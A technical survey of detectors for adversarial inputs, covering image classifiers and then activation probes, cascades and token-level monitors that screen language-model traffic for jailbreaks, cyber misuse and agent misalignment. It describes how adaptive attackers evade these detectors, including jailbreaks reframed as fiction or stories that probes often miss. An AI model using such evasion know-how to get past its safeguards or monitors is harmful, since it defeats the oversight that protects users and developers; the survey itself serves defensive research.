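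## Image detectors that read many layers or train against informed attacks, 2024–2026

Certified detectors cover only small perturbation budgets, so researchers have kept searching activations for traces of larger attacks. LID and the Mahalanobis detector score each layer separately and add up the results. Several newer detectors use the relationships between layers, and one uses a second network trained on attacks aimed at that second network.

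### Why activations shift under attack

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents a property of the image, such as fur or a wheel. That many directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm as long as each image activates only a few features.

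An attacker can make the interference add up. If the attack changes feature i by δᵢ, and that feature's direction overlaps with the direction of a target feature by oᵢ, the target appears to change by

Σ δᵢ · oᵢ, summed over all features i.

With 200 features, a change of 0.05 in each and an overlap of 0.1, each feature contributes only 0.005, but the total is 1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks whose superposition they could control. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then counted the active features in 100,000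 clean images and 100,000 attacked ones.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones, which may help explain why detectors that read late layers do well against PGD. But FGSM images activated only 1.7% more features there, and many detectors catch FGSM easily, so the feature count can't fully explain detection. The autoencoder may also need more features to describe any activations unlike those in its training data, whether or not interference caused them. Gorton and Lewis did not build a detector from these counts or try an attack that keeps the count low.

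Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured where in the network the effect of an attack grows. At every layer, they calculated the mean squared difference between the activations for a clean image and those for an altered version, then divided it by the difference at the layer before. They set a limit for each layer's ratio at three standard deviations above its mean for harmless crops, flips and random noise. Across twelve combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more layers, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all ratios.

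The growth was usually largest at the last step, into the logits, on CIFAR-10, but at the first step in the VGG networks trained on ImageNet. Part of the contrast between attacks and harmless changes comes from the choice of harmless changes. A flip alters many pixels a lot but keeps the label, while an attack starts with tiny changes and has to end with a different label, so its effect must grow more along the way. Measuring this growth requires the clean original, which a detector doesn't have, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

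### Random groups of neurons

In *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024) proposed a large bank of detectors from which the system draws a few at random for each input, so that an attacker can't check in advance which images will pass. If the detector is fixed, an attacker with a copy of it can make several thousand adversarial images offline and submit only the few that pass, even if it catches 99.9% of attacks.

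Each detector in the bank uses one fingerprint, the average activation of 50 randomly chosen units from the network's last layers. Fisher and colleagues reasoned that an attack mainly changes the units that determine the answer, while many other units keep some information about the true class.

For each class, they calculated the fingerprints of clean images and of images from other classes that an attack had moved into that class. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each group and looked for fingerprints whose two means lay far apart relative to the standard deviation. If the model gives an input the label y, the test computes

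Σ [log P_clean(Fᵢ | y) − log P_attack(Fᵢ | y)], summed over the fingerprints Fᵢ,

and flags the input if the result is too low. P_clean and P_attack are the two Gaussian densities.

Combining many weak fingerprints can produce a strong test. If a fingerprint's mean values for clean and adversarial inputs are one standard deviation apart, it catches only about 9% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Combining twenty independent fingerprints of this quality increases the separation to √20 (about 4.5) standard deviations, which is enough to catch 98% of attacks at the same false positive rate.

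The experimental result was close to that. With 20 fingerprints per class and a 1% false positive rate, the test caught 96.5% to 98.7% of attacked ImageNet images on the convolutional network Inception V3 and the vision transformer ViT. A version that used only the Gaussians for clean images caught 93.6% to 97.4%.

The attackers did not know about the detector. They used PGD and iterative FGSM, and stopped each attack once the wrong class reached 70% confidence. Each test used the same attack as the training. The experiment also used the 20 best of 100,000 candidate fingerprints, so it did not test the random selection that is supposed to stop an informed attacker. Such an attacker could try to make the last layers' activations resemble those of clean images in general, which would affect most fingerprints at once. A similar approach, optimising for several settings at once, had weakened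 randomised feature squeezing.

### Predicting one layer from another

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, train a small regression model to predict the activations of deep layers from those of early layers. They assume that an attack affects some layers much more than others, so a large prediction error suggests an attack.

Yun and colleagues predict in the opposite direction. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct earlier layers from the last one before the logits. Let e₁, …, e_K be the squared reconstruction errors for K layers. The recovery score is

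R = (log K − H) · log(mean of the eₖ),

where H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax. The first factor measures how concentrated the errors are. With four layers and equal errors, H is log 4 and the factor is 0. If one layer's error dominates, H is close to 0 and the factor is close to log 4, or about 1.39. The second factor grows with the average error.

A second score covers the logits, which have no later layer to reconstruct them from. The detector applies a few learned transformations to the image and measures how much the output changes relative to the intermediate activations. Yun and colleagues trained the transformations to keep the output stable for clean images, so an unusually large change is suspicious.

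To combine the two scores, the detector ranks each one against the scores of clean images, converts the rank to a position on a standard normal curve, and adds the squares of the two positions. If one score is higher than 97.7% of clean scores and the other is in the middle, the total is 2² + 0² = 4. Squaring makes unusually low scores suspicious too, so an attacker has to keep both scores near the middle of the clean range.

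When attackers were unaware of the detector, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.960 for Square Attack to 0.9999 for AutoAttack. On ImageNet it was 0.976 for FGSM, 0.9999 for PGD and 0.912 for C&W. At a 5% false positive rate and a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.3% of PGD images, 90.5% of C&W images, 88.9% of AutoAttack images and 84.8% of FGSM images. The two AutoAttack results must come from different runs or settings, because 6% of AutoAttack images in the test at 5% false positives scored below the median clean image, which rules out an AUROC above 0.97.

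An informed attacker did far better. Yun and colleagues ran PGD on an objective that rewarded misclassification and penalised the detector's score, again with a budget of 8/255. At 5% false positives, only 21% to 23% of these attacks failed, meaning that the image was either flagged or still classified correctly. Orthogonal-PGD, which adjusts its steps so that progress towards one goal does not undo progress towards the other, failed 34% of the time at 8/255 and 75% of the time at a smaller budget of 0.01.

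Having to evade the detector made the attacker's task harder. For 99.8% of successful PGD images, the direction that strengthened the misclassification partly opposed the direction that lowered the recovery score. Within a budget of 8/255, the attacker could usually still do both.

The detector looked much stronger when Yun and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained classifier. In one test, over 93% of informed attacks failed at a 5% false positive rate. In another, the detector raised the share of failed attacks from 55.9% to 83.1%. These figures may fall under stronger attacks or different restart strategies, which Yun and colleagues list as future work.

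Harmless changes to images also caused false positives. With a threshold set for 5% false positives on ordinary images, the detector flagged 35% of images with Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of image brought the rate back to about 5%, at the risk of missing more attacks.

Detectors like this one depend on the particular network whose activations they read. Replacing the network can change both the number of activations and their distribution, so *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) represents intermediate activations as graphs to adapt an existing detector to a new network.

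### Graphs of information flow

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and colleagues, 2026) represents a network's response to each image as a graph, because an attack may change which parts of the network are active together even if no single layer looks unusual. Each node is a filter or unit whose activation exceeds a threshold, and it stores the mean, size and sparsity of that activation. Edges connect nodes in successive layers and store the network's learned weights. A second neural network repeatedly combines each node's values with those of its neighbours, averages the results across the graph, and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

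For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a graph has about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained detectors on 800 clean and 800 attacked images per attack. When the training and test attacks were the same, the detectors caught between 89% and 99% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A detector trained on attacks with access to the model's gradients was 98.3% accurate on attacks without that access. Training on attacks without gradient access and testing on attacks with it gave between 96.7% and 100% accuracy.

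The transfer results are encouraging but rest on little data. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 attacked images, which is too small to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. The perturbation budget was also large, at up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

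The method is also slow. An initial estimate was 15 to 25 milliseconds to build a graph, but the measured time for the ResNet was 16 to 21 seconds. Ben Hmida and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for investigating incidents afterwards.

### Activations seen from outside

A company that installs a licensed model in a product may be unable to read the model's activations. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) measures them indirectly through the chip's power consumption, which varies with the numbers the chip processes. Paul and Zuzak placed a resistor in the power supply of each of two microcontrollers, the small chips that run many appliances, and recorded the voltage across it while the chip computed the model's last layer. The detector filters noise from the recording and compares it with a reference recording for the predicted class.

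Paul and Zuzak confirmed on handwritten digits that attacked images with unusual last-layer activations also had unusual power traces. In 318,400 tests on images and spoken commands, the detector raised no false alarms and missed 40 attacks, which were made with FGSM, PGD or C&W.

The absence of false alarms is hard to reconcile with the published formula, which divides the deviation from the average clean trace by the standard error. The standard error shrinks as the number of reference traces grows. With about 100 traces, as in the examples, the stated threshold would flag nearly two thirds of clean inputs, so the actual calculation was presumably different.

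Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knew the threshold and reduced the perturbation until the detector stopped flagging the image. In all 500 runs, the model's answer was correct again by then. But this attacker never searched for a perturbation that produced a normal power trace, for example by imitating how the last layer responds to real members of the wrong class. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who optimises against it.

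### A verifier trained against informed attacks

Metzen and colleagues found in 2017 that their detector was harder to fool after training on attacks aimed at it. *Learning to Verify*, published in November 2026, applies this idea to a complete second classifier, called the verifier. The original classifier f supplies the label. The verifier g starts as a copy of f, and only g changes during training.

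For each training image x with the correct label y, the method chooses a wrong label r and searches for an image u that minimises

ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r),

within an L∞ distance of 8/255 from x. The loss ℓ is small when a network gives the stated label a high probability. The first term therefore makes the classifier answer r, and the second makes the verifier lose sight of the correct label. The third term, G, is small when the classifier's activations for u look like those of genuine members of class r. The search takes seven PGD steps.

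G compares an image's activations with a signature for each class. To build each signature, the researchers selected up to 256 late activations that best distinguished real members of the class from images that an attack had moved into it. The signature records each activation's typical value in clean images and how much it varies. G penalises an image whose activations are far from the signature of r or closer to that of another class.

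The verifier learns to give both x and u the correct label y. An additional term keeps its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's. As the verifier improves, the search must find images that are difficult for the new version.

Once training ends, the system no longer needs the signatures. The classifier picks a label ŷ, and the score is

s(x) = 1 − π(ŷ | x),

where π(ŷ | x) is the probability that the verifier gives to that label. Each label has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of the clean images with that label exceed it. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.30, for a score of 0.70. If the verifier is often unsure about cats and their threshold is 0.85, the image passes. If the classifier had answered "ship", with a threshold of 0.40, the same score would lead to a refusal.

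The researchers tested the system on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The attackers knew both networks and optimised against them at the same time. Each test used 1,000 images that the classifier had assigned to the attacker's chosen class, and the table gives averages over three training runs.

| Images | Informed attack | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | Passed the class-specific thresholds |
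|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD (L∞, 8/255) | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W (L2, 3.0) | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | PGD (L∞, 8/255) | 0.808 | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN | C&W (L2, 3.0) | 0.715 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | PGD (L∞, 8/255) | 0.799 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10 | C&W (L2, 3.0) | 0.879 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

The class-specific thresholds flagged between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean images.

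Two other L∞ attacks, neither used to train the verifier, gave almost the same results as PGD. One was APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack, and the other refined AutoAttack images with PGD. This is only modest evidence that the verifier generalises, because both attacks search the same L∞ region with related methods.

The L2 attack was a harder test, and image size may explain why the results differ so much. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. The L2 attack could go up to 3.0, well beyond anything in the training. STL-10 images have nine times as many colour values, so the same change per value gives a distance of 5.2, which is more than the L2 attack allowed.

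The same study attacked four simpler detectors, optimising each attack against the detector's own score. The four scores came from the classifier's confidence, its logits, a simplified Mahalanobis distance and a logistic regression on activations. On CIFAR-10, between 98% and 100% of the attacked images passed each detector. AUROC was between 0.005 and 0.031, so the attacked images nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones.

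In the ablation tests, which removed one part of the method at a time, nearly all of the improvement came from training against informed attacks. Without it, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 and the share of attacks that passed rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing the signatures improved detection, raising the AUROC against PGD from 0.791 to 0.832 and lowering the share of attacks that passed from 57.2% to 51.1%, averaged over three runs. The signatures did make the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and slightly more accurate on SVHN.

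The verifier is therefore close to an ordinary adversarially trained classifier that makes a second prediction. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the fixed classifier. Using it only as a check keeps the fixed classifier's more accurate labels, but the system refuses about one clean image in twenty.

The 39% detection rate is not directly comparable with the rates of about 85% to 99.98% reported for the other recent detectors, because those rates come from attacks that took no account of the detector. Yun and colleagues found that, with the same classifier, perturbation budget and false-positive rate, their detector stopped 99.3% of PGD attacks by unaware attackers but only about a fifth of attacks by informed ones. The verifier stopped 43% of informed L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, but the networks and the attackers' goals differed too much to rank the two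 detectors.

The verifier's claimed detection rate is also plausible under the check that Tramèr applied to earlier claims. With 5.6% false positives, 57.2% missed attacks and a classifier error of 7%, his bound implies a classifier that is about 30% accurate under attacks of up to 4/255, well below the 79% reached by the best classifier in his 2022 comparison. The theorem would also allow a much better detector at this perturbation size.

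## Activation detectors for language models, 2023–2026

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smallest possible edit replaces one token with another, and a jailbreak usually has no clean original to stay close to, so guarantees that depend on a perturbation budget don't apply. A jailbreak's meaning is still constrained, because it must convey the harmful request in a form the model can interpret.

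Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, divide a prompt into a goal and a framing. The goal might be a guide to cheating in online exams, and the framing a film script in which a character explains how to do it. They suppose that the model complies when

ω(F) · (r − b) > U,

where r and b list the rewards and penalties of doing the task, ω(F) gives the weight that the framing F puts on each consideration, and U is a threshold. Suppose there are two considerations, helpfulness with a net value of 3 and harm with a net value of −5, and U is 0. A plain request that weights them 0.4 and 0.6 gets −1.8, and the model refuses. A fictional framing that shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 gets 1.4, and the model complies, although the task is the same. This is a way of thinking about jailbreaks, not a mechanism that anyone has measured.

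### Perplexity filters

Many of the jailbreaks that worried developers in 2023 ended in a suffix that an algorithm had assembled token by token. These suffixes usually looked like gibberish, which suggested a simple test. Alon and Kamfonas, in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), examined filters that use a language model to measure how improbable a prompt is. For a prompt of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ,

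perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)), summed over all i,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

A perplexity filter can miss a short suffix in a long prompt. If 180 tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 35. The filter can avoid this by scoring short windows of text separately, since a window that contains only the suffix still scores 5,000.

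Measuring perplexity over windows doesn't help against fluent jailbreaks. Attackers write many of these by having a language model rephrase the request, so the text is almost bound to be predictable to other language models. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch much of ordinary people's writing. This is why the perplexity test of Tehabsim and colleagues did well on SAA suffixes but poorly across the full range of jailbreaks.

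### Linear probes

A model's activations give a detector more usable evidence than the text alone, because the model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it.

The simplest detector that reads activations is a linear probe. It takes the activations h of one layer at one token and computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The list w has one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Developers run the model on prompts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. They then adjust w and b, without changing the model, until p is close to 1 for harmful prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones.

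*Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes inside a working language model and gives a small example with a probe for insults. A compliment about a recipe scored 0.025 (−3.7 before the sigmoid), and the model answered. An insult scored 0.991 (4.7 before the sigmoid), above the threshold of 0.5, and the software stopped the answer after one token.

A linear probe adds very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked better, and beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

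### From tokens to a prompt

A prompt has many tokens, so the detector has to pool their scores into one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. Let sⱼ be the score of token j before σ is applied.

- The mean adds up all the scores and divides by the number of tokens.
- A moving average computes Eⱼ = 0.5 · sⱼ + 0.5 · Eⱼ₋₁ at every token and takes the highest value. Scores of 0, 0, 8 and 8 give averages of 0, 0, 4 and 6, so the result is 6.
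- Attention computes a weighted mean in which the weights depend on the activations, so the probe can learn which tokens matter.
- Rolling attention computes such a weighted mean within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

Suppose a prompt contains 10,000 tokens, of which 20 consecutive harmful tokens score 8 and the rest score −2. The mean is −1.98, almost the same as it would be without the harmful passage, while the best ten-token window scores 8. Taking a maximum, however, can cause false positives on long prompts. If only one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would still contain about nine of them.

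Both problems showed up when Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless long prompts in their tests averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly program code.

| Pooling | Training prompts | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe | Short | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average of a linear probe | Short | 1.7% | 13.6% |
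| Attention | Short | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | Short | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention | Short and long | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory. Rolling attention performed nearly as well without training on long prompts.

### Detectors fitted to harmless prompts

Probes are supervised detectors, which learn from examples of what they should catch. Farzam and colleagues' FrameShield is an anomaly detector, which fits its model of normality to about 1,200 benign prompts. It finds their principal subspace, the directions in which their representations vary most, and scores a new prompt by its distance from that subspace. With v for the prompt's representation, μ for the benign mean and the principal directions as the columns of U, this distance is

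s = ‖(v − μ) − U Uᵀ(v − μ)‖.

Multiplying by U Uᵀ keeps the part of the deviation that lies within the subspace, so s measures the rest. If benign prompts vary only along the horizontal axis of a plane and have their mean at the origin, a prompt at (3, 0.1) scores 0.1 and a prompt at (0.5, 2) scores 2. The second scores higher even though it is closer to the mean. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the benign scores, so the expected false-positive rate on similar benign prompts is 5%.

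The representation v is not the raw activation. Farzam and colleagues first train a small network to split a layer's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing, and FrameShield reads only the second. The training data are pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. The loss has three terms:

L = L_contrast + λ₁ · L_overlap + λ₂ · L_rebuild.

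The first term pulls two prompts' goal lists together if the prompts share a goal and pushes them apart if they don't, and it does the same for framings. The second is the average squared dot product of the goal and framing lists, which discourages them from encoding the same information. The third is small when a decoder can rebuild the original activations from both lists, so the network can't simply discard information. Farzam and colleagues don't force the overlap to zero, because some goals and framings don't fit together in a coherent prompt.

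FrameShield's threshold and subspace come from harmless prompts alone, but its concept of framing comes from pairs developed from a seed set that included jailbreaks.

### Topic, attack or unfamiliarity

A detector may give a high score because the topic is harmful, because the prompt shows signs of an attack, such as an elaborate role-play, or merely because the prompt differs from the detector's training data. Other prompts can separate these explanations, but test sets that contrast jailbreaks with everyday questions can't, because the jailbreaks differ from the questions in all three respects.

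| Test prompt | If the detector reads topic | If it reads signs of attack | If it reads unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words | High score | Low score | Depends on the training data |
| Harmless question about the same subject | High score | Low score | Depends on the training data |
| Harmless request in a jailbreak's framing | Low score | High score | Usually a high score |
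| Harmless request in a rare language or format | Low score | Low score | High score |

Kramár and colleagues' rolling-attention probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so the topic clearly affects the false-positive rate. The probe missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests. It missed only 2.4% when published jailbreak techniques disguised the same kind of request, perhaps because a conspicuous disguise is itself a warning sign. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as stories, the probe missed 42.5%. A probe can therefore perform well on well-known jailbreaks and poorly on ones that read naturally.

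In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on each layer of a model to tell safe inputs from plainly harmful ones, with no attacks in the training data. Attacked inputs, which disguise the harm, generally scored between the two groups. The disguise weakened the signs of harm but didn't remove them from the middle layers, even when it changed the model's answer.

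LoD passes an input's list of layer scores through a small network trained to reproduce such lists for safe inputs, and flags the input if the network reproduces its list badly. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 against five attacks on three models. But the safe training examples were everyday questions about pictures, so harmful requests differed from them whether or not an attack was used. These results therefore don't show how LoD would treat a harmless question about explosives.

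A similar doubt applies to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), which found that jailbreaks and benign prompts form distinct patterns in the activations of several open models. Some of these were base models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests, so the separation can't come only from a safety mechanism under attack. It could partly reflect differences in subject or style.

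Detectors can also learn spurious correlations from their training data. A 2024 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread described classifiers that relied on a feature that responded to the formatting of academic papers, which happened to correlate with harmless prompts in the synthetic training data. Evaluators can test for this problem by changing only the format of a harmful request and checking whether the detector's score falls.

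### The Gemini probes

The Gemini study, published in January 2026, concerns input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its findings shaped the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in public versions of Gemini. These probes are meant to detect harmful requests, disguised or not, so many of the inputs they should catch aren't adversarial in the sense used so far. They catch a jailbreak to the extent that its purpose is still detectable in the activations.

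Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to wrongly flagging unrelated traffic, 5 to missing an attack, and 2 to wrongly flagging a harmless question about security. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much it matters not to disturb ordinary users. The table compares the rolling-attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received each prompt with instructions to classify it.

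| Test prompts | Rolling-attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attack prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
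| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does surprisingly well given that it costs over 10,000 times less to run. Kramár and colleagues go further and write that one variant outperforms all the language models they tested as classifiers, but in their table that variant has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncertainty is large enough that the order could change.

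On its own, such a probe would still interrupt too many people, because a false-positive rate of 0.7% means about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. Activation detectors also remain weak against informed attackers. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Cheap probes that call costlier classifiers

Developers deal with the false alarms by using a cascade, in which a probe scores every prompt and a slower, better classifier checks only those selected by the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is at most τ₁, flags it if the score is at least τ₂, and sends it to a language model if the score is in between.

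This arrangement can be more accurate than the language model alone, because the two make different mistakes and the probe's verdict is used when its score is extreme. With Flash as the second stage, the error was lowest when the probe sent it about 8% of prompts. The researchers also report that a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, presumably at a setting that sent it less text. Again, the error bars were wide.

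Anthropic's design gives the probe less control over refusals. Its earlier Constitutional Classifiers screened the user's input and the model's output separately. They were trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generated from a constitution, a written list of what is allowed and what is not. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) starts from an "exchange classifier", which judges the reply together with the prompt. In the cascade, an alarm from the first stage only sends the exchange to the second stage and never leads directly to a refusal, so the first stage can tolerate many false alarms.

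Suppose the first stage passes on 98% of attacks and 5% of clean exchanges, and the second flags 95% of those attacks and 2% of those clean exchanges. The cascade then has a true-positive rate of 0.98 · 0.95 = 93% and a false-positive rate of 0.05 · 0.02 = 0.1%, while the more compute-intensive second classifier runs on only about 5% of traffic. The rates multiply in the same way in Li and Li's 2016 chain of image classifiers. The second stage cannot catch the 2% of attacks that the first stage misses, because it never receives them.

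Anthropic's cascade was about as robust as running the exchange classifier on all traffic, and a version without probes needed 5.4 times less computation. The developers then trained linear probes to reduce computation further, and found that combining a probe with an external classifier worked better than either alone. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a specialised chip for language models, a linear probe on Claude's activations now screens all traffic and sends what it flags to a probe and an exchange classifier working together.

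OpenAI has used the same structure without a probe. *Exstill* describes how the company guards against biological misuse of GPT-5's reasoning models. A fast classifier identifies relevant topics, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. The first stage only detects the topic, which is acceptable because the second can clear legitimate users such as biology students.

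A second stage adds much less if it misses the same attacks as the first. An August 2026 study of seven safeguards examined this possibility. What the user or reviewer receives after a flag is a separate choice.

### Scoring every token

A prompt may look harmless until the model starts to act on it, especially when the model is an agent that runs commands for hours, so two developers run their detectors continuously.

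OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic in layers. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what they flag, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. SecurityWeek reports that the activation classifiers inspect the model at every token it generates. The monitoring is aimed mainly at agents that misbehave on their own rather than at users who attack them, but the technique is the same. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI also monitors all uses of its Astra model that involve tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

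The company explained in November how it trains activation classifiers. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compare the design with others. A small neural network first processes each token's activations into a list z. The classifier then computes an attention-weighted mean over everything so far,

uₜ = Σ exp(q · zᵢ)(v · zᵢ) / Σ exp(q · zᵢ), summed over tokens i up to t,

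where q and v are learned. Older tokens gradually lose weight. Because q is fixed after training, the classifier only has to keep running totals of the two sums, so a new token costs no more at the end of a long session than at the beginning.

Alfano and colleagues work at Reflection AI, and their own Iris Cyber Probe (ICP) watches the company's Beam model for help with cyberattacks. It compresses the 5,120 activations that enter one layer into 64 numbers and updates a memory of 128 numbers at every token. The memory follows the rule

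cₜ = (1 − gₜ) · cₜ₋₁ + gₜ · c̃ₜ,

applied to each of its 128 entries. The new content c̃ₜ and the share gₜ that it replaces both depend on the current token. If gₜ stays at 0.1, about a third of an old entry survives ten tokens later. If the probe learns to keep gₜ near 0, the entry lasts much longer, so a request from early in the conversation can still affect how the probe scores a command.

ICP learned from about a million labelled chunks of conversation, each covering a single request, action or explanation. A language model assigned the labels by answering a series of policy questions. Because each chunk has its own label, the probe can learn to flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if Beam refuses it.

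The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. They compared ICP with Kimi K3, a large language model that received each chunk along with the conversation before it.

| Result on test conversations | ICP, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting | ICP, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 65.0% | 27.7% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
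| Harmful conversations caught | 80.2% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 0.98% | 1.22% | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 1.59% | 0.85% | 10.83% | 7.21% |

ICP's headline result is the 93.1%, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, but at that setting it also flagged more harmless chunks. The two were almost equal at identifying which conversations contained any harm, and ICP's real advantage is in locating the harm within a conversation. Most of its false alarms on chunks were in harmful conversations, where it flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless conversations. Some may not have been errors, since the researchers found that many of the flagged chunks looked harmful despite their labels. ICP also had the benefit of training on labels from the same workflow as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

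False-positive rates varied widely by type of traffic. At the 5% setting, ICP flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users and 5.7% of 750 harmless security requests. It flagged 19.3% of harmless conversations from the security company Gray Swan, though with a large margin of error. Kimi K3, which read each coding session as a whole, flagged 0.03% of them.

To test ICP on jailbreaks, Alfano and colleagues replayed an automated agent's attacks against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The agent had never received feedback from ICP, so the result measures protection against an attacker unaware of it. Even so, at least one successful attack went undetected for 16 of 88 harmful behaviours.

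How much the probe slows the model depends on the hardware. With 64 simultaneous users and four graphics processors, running the probe on one of the four reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss in output to 0.6%. The paper's summary gives this figure, which doesn't account for the extra processor. Output per processor falls by about 20%.

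### Thresholds after a model update

A probe is trained on the activations of one particular model, and companies replace their models often. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, published in November 2026, Shire and Kim trained linear probes on public models, set the thresholds for 1% false positives, and then ran the probes on updated versions of the same models without changing the probes or thresholds. They tested 16 updates, some on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

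In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed this increase.

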